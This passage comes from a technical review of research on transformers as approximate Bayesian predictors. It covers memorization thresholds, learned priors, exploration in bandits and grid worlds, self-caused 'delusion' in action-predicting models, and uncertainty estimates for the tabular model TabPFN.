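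Lack of data does not explain this, since the network saw about 3,900 sequences for each of the 32,768 tasks. The ideal result also requires enough capacity and training that reaches the lowest loss. Capacity has some effect. In a smaller network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold, but widening the larger network did not. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Training the smaller network four times as long did not change its threshold.

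Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was simply storing the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorizing prior with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the resulting predictor. The threshold also rose slowly with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, even though the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

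The network's uncertainty depends heavily on which prior it has learned. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 32,768 training tasks is about one unit away from a typical new task. After 15 examples, the exact memorizing predictor puts nearly all its probability on one or a few training tasks near the new one. It then predicts the next outcome with a variance not much above the noise variance of 0.25, but its average squared error is more than 1. The generalizing predictor adds about 0.3 to the variance because it doesn't know the coefficients, which is correct for a new task.

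### Generalization that appears and then fades

With fewer tasks, a network can generalize for part of its training and then stop generalizing. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a similar regression problem and tracked their error on new tasks. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error fell towards that of the generalizing predictor and then rose to that of the memorizing one, a pattern Panwar and colleagues had reported in 2024. With 362 tasks or more, the networks settled near the generalizing predictor and stayed there.

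This threshold is far below 16,384, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different networks and noise levels. Carroll and colleagues also located the threshold by where training ended, while Raventós and colleagues located it by the direction in which more data moved the network.

Carroll and colleagues explain the fading as a changing balance between loss and complexity. They borrow a formula from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n training samples, the log odds in favor of the generalizing solution over the memorizing one are approximately

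(λ_mem − λ_gen) log n − (L_gen − L_mem) n.

L is the average loss of each solution. λ, the local learning coefficient, is an effective parameter count that accounts for weight changes that barely affect the output. The complexity term grows with log n and the loss term with n, so a simpler solution can be favored when n is small and a more complex one with lower loss when n is large. If λ differs by 20 and L by 0.01, the switch comes after about 20,000 samples. Adding tasks makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, which delays the switch. With a gap of 40 in λ and 0.005 in L, it comes after about 91,000 samples.

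Measurements partly support this account. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the generalizing solution at about the point where fading began. It unexpectedly leveled off above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks had not fully memorized their tasks. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, whereas the networks were trained by gradient descent. Taken literally, it implies that every network trained on a finite set of tasks will eventually memorize them, but those above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including limited capacity and too little training, but leave the question open.

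Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar account into numerical predictions. They studied regression, a classification task, and draws from urns with balls of several colors, which extend coin tossing to more than two outcomes. They model the network's prediction as a blend,

w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction,

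where the log odds of w are

γ N^(1−a) ΔL − (K_mem^b − K_gen^b) ln 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. K is a predictor's complexity, which they estimate by compressing its code and data with standard file compressors. They fit only a, b and γ, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs for each configuration.

Across 72 configurations, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. For urns, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with those of the networks. The model also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorized more, which the model represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. The complexity estimate is less certain than the fit suggests, because in three classification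 configurations the researchers had to multiply the generalizing predictor's code size by five.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more like the generalizing predictor. In their regression runs, networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing one faster. They expect such networks to memorize eventually, though under their formula this could take practically forever when the two predictors are nearly identical. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway. Neither side's finite runs can establish what unlimited training would do.

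Researchers also disagree over whether to call the generalizing networks Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues say the networks are not Bayesian, because they don't use the prior in their training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the networks' behavior is close to Bayesian if one includes a preference for simple predictors.

The blend resembles an average over two priors, but it doesn't fully account for uncertainty about which one is right. Its weight depends on training alone, whereas a Bayesian reasoner would also update the weight on the context. Suppose a reasoner starts with equal weight on the uniform mint and the mint of nearly fair coins described earlier, with α = β = 10. After ten heads in a row, the two priors give another head a probability of 0.92 and 0.67, so a fixed equal blend predicts 0.79. But ten heads are about 20 times as probable under the uniform prior, and a reasoner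 who updates the weights accordingly predicts 0.90. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from the training tasks, so it has not been tested on the contexts where such updating would matter most.

### The same effects in recovered posteriors

These studies all compare predictions, but different posteriors can give the same predictions. Aswadi and colleagues therefore looked for both effects in the posteriors that they recovered from rollouts. They used regression, urns with 12 colors, and Markov chains, in which each item depends on the one before and θ is a table of transition probabilities. Because order matters in a Markov chain, they estimated θ from the counts of each ordered pair of consecutive items in a rollout. They trained their regression networks on log loss to output a full distribution, because a mean alone is not enough to sample a rollout.

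The recovered prior matched the set of training tasks when there were 8 tasks for regression and urns and 4 for Markov chains. In all three settings, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior towards the generalizing one as the number of tasks grew. With 32 tasks for regression and urns and 8 for Markov chains, generalization appeared and then faded. For urns with contexts of 16 draws, the shift towards generalization with more tasks was visible in the posteriors but not in the predictions.

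When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network trained on eight tasks a context from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one. This mismatch remains unexplained. As the previous section noted, it could come from the network's posterior or from the rollouts. A test of exchangeability that takes little compute would help to decide between them, but none exists yet for trained networks. The evidence for the two effects is also limited to one training run for each number of tasks.

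### Changing the prior from sequence to sequence

Above the threshold, a network generalizes better than the best fit to its data, but it still uses a single prior. A network can learn to allow for uncertainty about η if η varies between training sequences (see the section on hyper-parameters). If half the sequences come from the uniform mint and half from the mint of nearly fair coins, the ideal network learns the updated prediction of a 0.90 probability of heads after ten heads.

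*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced prior-fitted networks, which train on synthetic data sets from a chosen prior and then predict for a new data set in one pass. In one experiment, the researchers generated data from Gaussian processes and drew new hyper-parameters for each data set, so the network learned to approximate the average over hyper-parameters directly. Empirical Bayes, a common alternative, uses only the best-fitting values. Sampling many plausible values approximates the average more faithfully but is slow. The paper reports speedups of more than 200 times over existing methods in several settings.

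A hyper-parameter can vary only within a family that someone has chosen. Cannella and colleagues use the accident-rate problem described earlier to ask how much of this restriction one can remove. Their algorithm generates each training sequence as follows.

1. Choose k rates uniformly between 0 and a known maximum A, where k is a constant times log n / log log n, rounded up.
2. Give them random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely.
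3. Draw a rate for each of n drivers from the resulting prior.
4. Draw a count for each driver from the Poisson distribution with that rate.

The network takes the counts as input and is trained to minimize the squared error of its estimated rates. Poisson noise blurs the rates so much that a prior with only k possible rates, if they are well placed, can produce almost the same distribution of counts as a smooth prior.

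The ideal estimator's regret, meaning its excess squared error over an estimator that knows the true prior, shrinks roughly as 1/n, as mentioned earlier. The exact bound is

C log³ n / (n (log log n)²)

for every true prior between 0 and A, where C depends on A and on the constant in the first step. No estimator can guarantee a bound that is better by more than a factor of about log n.

The proof relies on posterior contraction, the tendency of a posterior (here, one over priors) to concentrate around the truth as data accumulate. Whatever the true prior is, the training scheme gives at least a small probability to priors that produce nearly the right distribution of counts. Priors that produce a clearly different distribution start with more weight but lose it exponentially as counts arrive. The squared distance between the inferred and true distributions of counts then shrinks to about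 log² n / (n log log n). Converting this to an error in the estimated rates adds a factor of log n / log log n, which gives the bound.

The experiments tested whether a real transformer comes close to this ideal. Cannella and colleagues trained one on lists of 512 counts, with A = 50 and k = 10, and tested it on priors generated by two other methods. Over 4,096 runs on lists of the same length, it had lower regret than the standard method, which fits a prior by maximum likelihood. The researchers present the scheme as a proof of concept and expect more careful tuning to improve it.

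To check the network's calculations directly, the researchers trained other networks on mixtures of only 2, 5 or 10 priors, for which the exact answer is easy to compute. These networks' estimates were close to the exact answer. The experiments also confirmed that such networks treat a list longer than those in training as if it had the training length. On these longer lists, their estimates best matched an exact calculation that counted each driver as a fraction of an observation, roughly the training length divided by the test length.

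### Distributions over priors and over weights

Researchers with a fixed set of real tasks can't draw new priors at will, but they can keep several candidate priors and weight each by how well it fits the tasks. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) starts with a distribution over priors and multiplies the probability of each prior by a power of the probability that prior gives to the training data. Empirical Bayes picks the single prior that maximizes this second factor, whereas PACOH keeps the whole distribution. For a new task, PACOH applies Bayes' rule under each candidate prior and averages the predictions.

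The weighting comes from a bound on the error on new tasks, and the power depends on the bound's settings. In the factory example with five readings, a flat starting distribution and a power of one would recover the full Bayesian variance of 2.4 for a new object. A power of one half would double the uncertainty about η and raise the variance to 2.8. For neural networks, nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so the method represents it with a small set of priors that it adjusts together.

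A distribution over the network's weights serves a similar purpose, since the weights are where a trained sequence model stores its estimate of the prior. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, apply two approximate versions to a six-layer transformer. One maintains a normal distribution over all the weights during training. The other fits a normal distribution to the last layer's weights after training. In each task the network sees examples of

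z = θ₁x + θ₂y (mod p),

where "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p, and has to predict z for a new x and y.

These experiments sample several sets of weights and apply the entropy formula with the weights in place of θ, so "epistemic" here means uncertainty about the weights. Each sampled network's prediction already averages over θ, so uncertainty about θ counts as aleatoric.

If the network's only parameter in the factory example is its estimate of η, the exact posterior for that parameter has a variance of 0.4. Averaging over this posterior gives the correct total variance of 2.4, which the variance formula splits into 0.4 epistemic and 2 aleatoric. But half of the variance counted as aleatoric comes from not knowing the object's weight, and further readings would reduce that half.

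In the arithmetic task, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, because θ and the inputs determine z exactly. The measured aleatoric part was still substantial, and it fell as the number of examples in the context rose from 1 to 32, which would make sense if it were largely uncertainty about θ. Some of it must come from the network's limitations, though, because accuracy kept improving well beyond two examples, and two suitable examples are enough to determine θ₁ and θ₂ when p is prime.

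Qchohi and Rossi also replaced some of the z values in the context with random numbers, leaving the final question intact. Both parts of the uncertainty rose. They had expected mainly the epistemic part to rise, because noise makes the task harder to infer, but under their definition greater uncertainty about θ should raise the aleatoric part. The epistemic part may have risen because the networks had never trained on corrupted examples, so nothing forced different sets of weights to give similar predictions for them. It rose more for the last-layer method than for the distribution over all the weights, so the size of the increase depends on the approximation.

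The epistemic part of the uncertainty dominated when there were few training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 or 512, when the networks began to solve new tasks. The drop coincided with grokking, a sudden improvement on new cases long after a network has fitted its training data. This order is the reverse of that in the regression networks that generalized first and memorized later. One could therefore use the drop to detect generalization without knowing the right answers.

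| Remedy | What it uses to learn about the prior | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| New hyper-parameters or priors for each sequence (Müller and colleagues; Cannella and colleagues) | The context | The distribution of priors used in training |
| A distribution over priors (Rothfuss and colleagues) | The training tasks | The candidate priors and their starting weights |
| A distribution over weights (Qchohi and Rossi) | The training data | The network's design and the approximation |

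Training on varied priors helps most when a context contains many values of θ drawn from the same prior, as a list of drivers does. With only one θ in the context, the prediction depends heavily on the range of priors in the simulation. If the only evidence about the prior is a handful of training tasks, a distribution over priors or weights can account for the small number of tasks.

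## Experiments in exploration and choice

Decisions are a practical test of the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, because trying an option is informative only if the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Mittal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a fair coin and a trick coin that has not been examined. Suppose the trick coin always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely, so that the forecast for the first toss of either coin is 50% heads. A game lasts 100 tosses, each head scores one point, and the player picks a coin for each toss. A player who stays with the fair coin scores 50 points on average. A player who tosses the trick coin first, keeps it if it lands heads and otherwise switches to the fair coin scores 74.75 on average.

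Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. They measure performance by regret, the gap between what the player earns and what the best single option would have earned. Here the better coin would earn 75 points on average, so testing the trick coin first has an expected regret of 0.25.

Thompson sampling is a simple rule for such problems. On each turn, the player draws one θ from the posterior and picks the option that would be best if that θ were the true value. The player therefore picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best one. In the coin game, the trick coin has two heads in half of the draws, so the player soon tries it, and every choice after that toss is correct. The expected regret is about 0.5 points, however long the game lasts.

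### Conditioning on doing better than before

Dai and colleagues based their algorithm, ICEE (in-context exploration-exploitation), on the idea that a sequence model's predictions already contain epistemic uncertainty. For each training game, they join many attempts, or episodes, into one sequence. The hidden θ, such as the location of a goal, stays the same across the sequence. A transformer learns to predict each action from the current state, the history and two signals computed in hindsight. The first is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The second is a flag that equals 1 if the episode's total reward was higher than that of every earlier episode.

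When the network plays a new game, its weights stay fixed and the flag is always 1, so it samples actions that would be likely if the current episode were going to set a record. Since the reward for the rest of the episode is still unknown, a second network predicts it, and the algorithm samples a value from that prediction after tilting it towards high rewards. At the end of the episode, the algorithm replaces the flag and the sampled rewards in the context with their true values.

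Ordinary maximum likelihood would also teach the network the habits of whoever collected the data. By Bayes' rule, the distribution it learns is

p(a | R, o, H) ∝ p(R | a, o, H) π(a | o),

where a is the action, R the two signals, o the current state, H the history and π the collector's policy. Suppose that moving left and moving right are equally likely to lead to a record, but the collector went left two thirds of the time. Two thirds of the record episodes would then show a move to the left. To remove this bias, Dai and colleagues multiply the loss for each action by u/π, where u is the action's probability under a uniformly random policy. Moves to the left get a weight of 3/4 and moves to the right a weight of 3/2, so the two directions count equally.

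The first experiment tested ICEE on optimization. The task was to find the lowest of 1,024 points on each of 16 standard test functions, using as few evaluations as possible. Each evaluation counted as an episode. ICEE needed about as many evaluations as a standard method that fits a Gaussian process to the values found so far and then evaluates the most promising point. ICEE was about ten times faster because it didn't have to fit a model during the search. A version without the reweighting did noticeably worse.

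They then tested it on small grid worlds. In one, an agent has 20 steps per episode to find a hidden goal in a 9 × 9 room, and earns a point for each step it spends there. They mainly compared it with algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate the successive attempts of a learning algorithm. Dai and colleagues had no such attempts to train on, so they approximated them by sorting their training episodes from worst to best. The table gives average rewards over 100 games.

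| Episode | ICEE | Algorithm distillation, sorted episodes | Data collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.15 | 0.05 | 5.13 |
| 30 | 12.37 | 3.83 | 5.13 |
| 50 | 13.61 | 12.48 | 5.13 |

An agent that knew the goal and walked straight to it would average about 16.5. By episode 50, the difference between the two learning methods was within the margin of error, so ICEE's advantage is mainly that it improves faster. Algorithm distillation reproduces the pace of improvement in its training sequences, whereas ICEE can act on a discovery at once. The entropy of ICEE's action distribution also fell from episode to episode, as expected if the spread comes from not knowing where the goal is.

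In another version of the experiment, the data collector moved left two thirds of the time regardless of the goal, and all the test goals were on the right. ICEE clearly outperformed the variant without reweighting, and algorithm distillation failed.

### Why sampling a reward goes wrong

ICEE explores well using one-step predictions, but Mittal and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling with one-step predictions can have regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game. In their version, the player samples each option's next reward from the model's prediction and picks the option with the highest sample.

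Their proof uses a case with nothing left to learn. One option always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a normally distributed reward with a known negative mean μ and standard deviation τ. The player picks the losing option whenever its sampled reward is above zero, which has probability Φ(μ/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ = −0.5 and τ = 1, this happens on 31% of turns, and the player loses an average of 0.15 points per turn indefinitely. Genuine Thompson sampling would have no regret, because every draw of the mean would be −0.5.

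A rollout removes most of this noise, since its average reward is approximately a draw of the option's mean. Mittal and colleagues compared the two approaches on games with two options, one with much noisier rewards than the other. Across 1,000 games of 100 turns each, rollouts of 100 rewards reduced regret by up to 60% compared with single sampled rewards.

Another experiment tested active learning, in which a model chooses which inputs to have labeled. The inputs formed 100 clusters, some with noisy labels and some with nearly exact ones. A model that picks the input with the largest one-step variance wastes labels on noisy clusters. Picking the input whose rollout averages varied most gave the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. This advantage depends on the mixture of noise levels, because if all labels were equally noisy, the total variance and the epistemic variance would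 rank the inputs in the same order.

### Completing the table of rewards

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) develops the rollout approach into a full method. It uses a hypothetical table of the rewards that each option would give on every turn, of which the player has seen only a few entries. On each turn, the model fills in the missing entries by rollouts, and the player picks the option with the highest average in the completed table. The player then discards the generated entries and records the real reward.

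With K options, T turns and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per turn is at most

√(K log K / 2T) + √(KΔ / 2).

Δ is the model's excess log loss over a whole sequence of T rewards from one option, in natural-log units. With 10 options and 1,000 turns, the first term is 0.107, and an excess loss of only 0.001 adds 0.071. The bound requires the true rewards, but not the model's predictions, to be exchangeable.

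The second term does not shrink as the game gets longer, and Cai and colleagues give an example in which the regret does persist. If the learned prior wrongly rules out an option, the player never tries it and so never sees the data that would correct the mistake. A passive forecaster receives the data anyway, so the effect of a wrong prior usually fades. Small errors in a learned prior can therefore matter much more for choice than for prediction.

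In one comparison, every method used the same trained model and differed only in how it used the model's predictions. Sampling one reward for each option led to regret that grew in proportion to time. Another method drew many next rewards independently, without feeding them back into the context, and averaged them. This average approaches the predicted mean, so the method almost always picked the option that already looked best and explored too little. Cai and colleagues note that earlier papers had proposed sampling one reward but had tested it on problems with almost no noise, where the fault is hard to see.

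They also tested the method on news recommendation, with about 11,000 articles and a model that reads their headlines. For 2,280 articles not used in training, intervals from rollouts contained the article's average click rate as often as they should. An ensemble of 50 networks did very badly, because its members disagree only about the average click rate of articles with a given headline. That disagreement leaves out the uncertainty about θ, which is how far a particular article departs from that average. Using headlines reduced regret only somewhat compared with Thompson sampling from a uniform prior that ignored them.

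*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers problems in which new information arrives each turn, such as which user is visiting. In these problems, the model must generate future users as well as their responses.

### Predicting the best action

A one-step prediction can support exploration if it predicts the right thing. In the example with the losing option, the next reward is uncertain but the best action is not. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use this directly. They give a transformer a context of actions and rewards from a training task and teach it to predict the task's best action, a*. The earlier derivation applies with a* as the item to predict, so the ideal network outputs

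p(a* = a | c) = ∫ p(a* = a | θ) p(θ | c) dθ.

Unless there are ties, θ determines the best action a*, so p(a* = a | θ) is either 0 or 1. The aleatoric part is then zero, and all the uncertainty in the network's prediction of a* is epistemic. Sampling an action from this prediction is exactly Thompson sampling, although the network never draws a θ.

Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence for an ideally trained network and also test it. On bandits with five options and noisy rewards, their network's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and another standard algorithm. In another experiment, rewards depended linearly on features of the options. The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this linear structure, but the network learned to use the structure and did nearly as well as a specialized algorithm that was given the features.

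The main drawback is that training requires the best action for every task, so someone has to know θ or solve the task first. Lee and colleagues found that actions from agents trained separately on each task worked about as well as truly optimal ones. The prediction also doesn't show how much better one option is than another. If two options have almost the same average reward, the prediction can stay near 50–50 for thousands of turns even though the choice hardly matters. Rollouts estimate this difference but take far more computation at each decision. Cai and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a reward model as a simulator to train a network that predicts actions.

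### How far returns can replace best actions

ICEE uses returns, the rewards earned over an episode, instead of best-action labels. For the optimization tests, the reweighted formula makes the probability of choosing each point proportional to the probability that it beats the record. Dai and colleagues mention no noise in these tests. If there is none, the function determines which points beat the record, and uncertainty about any one point is purely epistemic.

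The spread of the action distribution still isn't purely epistemic. Even with no uncertainty about the function, the network would spread its choices evenly over all the points with values below the current record, whereas Thompson sampling would choose the lowest point. In the grid worlds, the goal and the agent's moves determine the rewards, but the returns in the training data also depend on the collector's random later moves. ICEE therefore meets the condition only approximately, in tasks where noise does little harm.

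Conditioning on a good result can fail to find the better option when rewards are noisy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the data collector picks each equally often, 50.5% of the successes come from the better option. A network that imitates the successful choices therefore picks it 50.5% of the time, which is only 1% of the way from an even split to always picking it. More data would not help, because the spread in the network's choices comes from chance in the rewards rather than uncertainty about the success rates.

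Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, but that the improvement is small when the choice of action has little effect on success. Conditioning on a return above a high threshold can make the improvement larger, at the risk of pursuing the wrong aim. A record is one such threshold. Suppose one option returns 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another returns 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a lucky result has set the record at 1.5, the worse option beats it 6.7% of the time and the better one practically never. A network conditioned on beating the record would almost always choose the worse option.

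### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Models that predict actions can also go wrong when they act on their own predictions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this failure delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and results. The model correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box and that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

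Now let the model choose. It samples a box at random, and the choice becomes part of its context. In training, the choice always revealed where the prize was, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The error lies in the posterior. After an action a and a reward r, the model in effect uses

p(θ | a, r) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(r | θ, a).

The factor p(a | θ) belongs there when the action came from someone who knew θ. When the model chose the action without knowing θ, the correct posterior is

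p(θ | do(a), r) ∝ p(θ) p(r | θ, a),

where "do" marks an action imposed from outside the process that produced the training data. The model can then learn from the effects of its action but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues use a bandit problem with five options to show what happens when a model treats its own choices as the expert's. The best option gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model tries an option and gets no reward, the probability that this option is best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. Treating the choice as the expert's raises it to 33%, so the model becomes more confident in an option that has just failed. The uncorrected model settled on a wrong option in two of three sample runs of 20 turns, while the corrected model found the best option in all three of its runs.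 Sampling an action from the corrected prediction is equivalent to sampling θ, which here identifies the best option, and then acting as the expert would for that θ. This is a form of Thompson sampling.

A model can learn the corrected prediction if an expert is available during training. The model takes its own action, which is added to the context, and the expert then shows what they would have done. The loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's answer. Recordings of an expert are not enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently.

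Lee and colleagues avoid the problem through their choice of training contexts. Their theorem requires each action in a context to depend only on what came before it in that context, not on private knowledge of θ. The factor p(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels. The network therefore learns the same predictions under any collection methods that meet this requirement and can produce the same contexts. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats this training as one case of a broader framework, also finds that the target prediction doesn't depend on the algorithm used to collect the contexts.

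Rollouts also feed a model's own samples back into its context, but only within one simulated future. Delusion would occur if the player kept the generated rewards as though they were real, so the method of Cai and colleagues discards them after every decision.

ICEE's grid worlds don't meet the condition in Lee and colleagues' theorem. The data collector knew where the goal was and headed for it with a probability that varied between episodes, so its moves were evidence about the goal, while the network's own moves are not. The reweighting corrects for the collector's influence on the action being predicted, but not on the actions already in the context.

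Falling entropy doesn't rule out delusion, because a deluded network also becomes more certain. The rising rewards are better evidence that ICEE's certainty was usually justified. Ortega and colleagues expect delusion to do little harm when observations are informative, and in these games one rewarded step reveals the goal. The risk is greatest before the agent finds the goal. In a harder version that gives a reward only once per episode, ICEE averaged 0.79 out of a possible 1 in its fiftieth episode. The experiment doesn't show whether delusion caused any of the failures.

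## Tests on models for tables of data

Most experiments described so far used tasks the researchers generated themselves. Someone who analyzes a real table, such as hospital records or house sales, has only that table and doesn't know what prior it came from. TabPFN, a transformer from the company Prior Labs, is the leading prior-fitted network in practical use on such data. It is trained on synthetic tables, each made by a program that draws a random rule θ, such as a chain of causes and effects among the columns, and generates rows from it. TabPFN learns to predict the label of a new row from the labeled rows in its context, so it can handle a real table without further training.

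The designers of the synthetic tables choose the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on that choice, and that later versions add missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers to make the synthetic tables more realistic. The trained network's predictions still don't account for uncertainty about whether the prior suits the table it is given.

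The newest model in Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) is TabPFN-3.5, from September 2026. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous model handles tables of up to a million rows and beats all other models on a standard benchmark in a single pass. The main test below used an older version, introduced in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) for tables of up to 50,000 rows.

### Why a search needs the epistemic part

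TabPFN approximates the posterior predictive distribution, so its output gives only total uncertainty. Prior Labs (2026) has since added an option that adjusts numerical predictions to fit held-out data. This improves the estimate of total uncertainty but does not separate it into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

TabPFN can guide a search, such as a chemist's search for the recipe with the highest yield. If the search favors options with high total uncertainty, it will keep testing noisy ones even when there is little left to learn about them, as in the active-learning experiment described earlier. Fortini and colleagues note that existing search methods built on TabPFN use total uncertainty.

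### Measuring how far the predictions moved

Fortini and colleagues estimate the epistemic part from how much the prediction moved as each item of the context arrived. For coins, let gₖ be the forecast for heads after k tosses, and let Δₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁ be the change caused by toss k. The estimate is

Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k²Δₖ², summed over k = 1, …, n

epistemic variance ≈ Vₙ/n.

To derive the formula, suppose tossing continued forever. The forecast would end up at θ, so the gap between θ and the current forecast is the sum of all future changes. When the martingale property holds, these changes are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their average squares. Toss k makes up about 1/k of the evidence, so Δₖ² shrinks roughly as V/k² for some constant V. The sum of V/k² over all k greater than n is about V/n. V can be estimated from the past changes, because each k²Δₖ² should be about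 V on average.

For a coin from the uniform mint that lands heads, tails, heads, tails, the calculation is:

| Toss | Result | Forecast before | Forecast after | k²Δₖ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.028 |
| 2 | Tails | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 3 | Heads | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.090 |
| 4 | Tails | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.160 |

The last column averages 0.097, and dividing by 4 gives an estimated epistemic variance of 0.024, compared with the exact value of 0.036. The estimate is low because the prior counts as two extra tosses, which makes the early changes smaller. If the tosses keep alternating, the estimate is 26% too low after 10 tosses and 5% too low after 200.

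With a table, the same calculation runs separately for each test point, with TabPFN predicting the label from the first row, then from the first two rows, and so on. The order of the rows affects these intermediate predictions but not the final one. In a table sorted by label, for example, the early changes would be misleadingly small, so Fortini and colleagues shuffle the rows first. The method needs no simulated data, but it requires one pass through the network for each row, and the total computation grows as the cube of the number of rows. This is practical for a thousand rows but not for the million that the latest versions of TabPFN accept.

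The tests also include a variant, Uₙ, which simulates many possible next rows and averages the squared change that each would cause. This variant is conceptually closer to the two-query calculation for coins described earlier.

### The conditions and the assumed rate

A trained network's forecasts usually drift a little, meaning that they change on average when the network adds its own samples. Fortini and colleagues prove that the posterior is still approximately normal, with variance Vₙ/n, under conditions weaker than the martingale property. The main ones are that:

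- the total drift still to come must shrink faster than 1/√n
- the squared drifts still to come must add up to much less than 1/n
- n times the sum of future squared changes must settle at a positive value.

Drifts in opposite directions can cancel in the first condition, whereas earlier theorems added up their absolute sizes.

These conditions assume that the posterior's standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n. The general theorem allows a slower rate, n^(−γ/2) with γ between 0 and 1, and changes the weights in the formula accordingly. Nobody can yet estimate γ reliably for TabPFN, so Fortini and colleagues set it to 1. If γ were actually 0.5, their formula would give a third of the correct variance.

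They checked the conditions on two small transformers trained on the uniform mint, one for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. Coins make the drift easy to compute, because the next toss has only two possible results. With the current forecast g, and forecasts g⁺ after another head and g⁻ after another tail, the drift is

g·g⁺ + (1 − g)·g⁻ − g.

In 16 rollouts of about 10,000 tosses from each network, both networks behaved as the new conditions require with γ = 1. Neither met the stricter condition that earlier theory requires for the same result.

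More training helped considerably. After 2,000 tosses, the briefly trained network's total remaining drift, squared, was about 64% of the sum of its remaining squared changes, compared with 0.5% for the network trained longer. The briefly trained network was also overconfident about coins with biases near 0 or 1. Its later changes implied a variance only 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct one.

These are the first positive results for any such conditions on a trained network, but the networks are tiny and the rollouts run far past the 1,024 tosses used in training. Fortini and colleagues did not check the new conditions on TabPFN, where the drift has to be estimated from simulated rows. In earlier tests of the stricter conditions, simulation noise had obscured the drift.

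### How often the intervals contain the truth

No one can compute the exact posterior for TabPFN's prior, so the main test measures coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Fortini and colleagues generated tables with ten features from three main sources. "Linear" has normal noise of constant size, "Dependent" has normal noise whose size varies with the features, and "Poisson" has rescaled counts. At each of 100 test points, they computed an interval for the true probability that the outcome falls below a fixed threshold, aiming for 95% coverage. They used 50 tables for each source and table size.

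They compared their method with a bootstrap and a copula method. The bootstrap runs TabPFN on 200 resampled versions of the data table. The copula method, which the next part explains, comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025). In the results table, "each" is the average coverage at single points, and "all" is the share of data tables for which a wider band contained the truth at all 100 points.

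| Source | Rows | Vₙ, each | Vₙ, all | Bootstrap, each | Copula, each | Copula, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dependent | 200 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Dependent | 500 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dependent | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
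| Poisson | 200 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Poisson | 500 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Poisson | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

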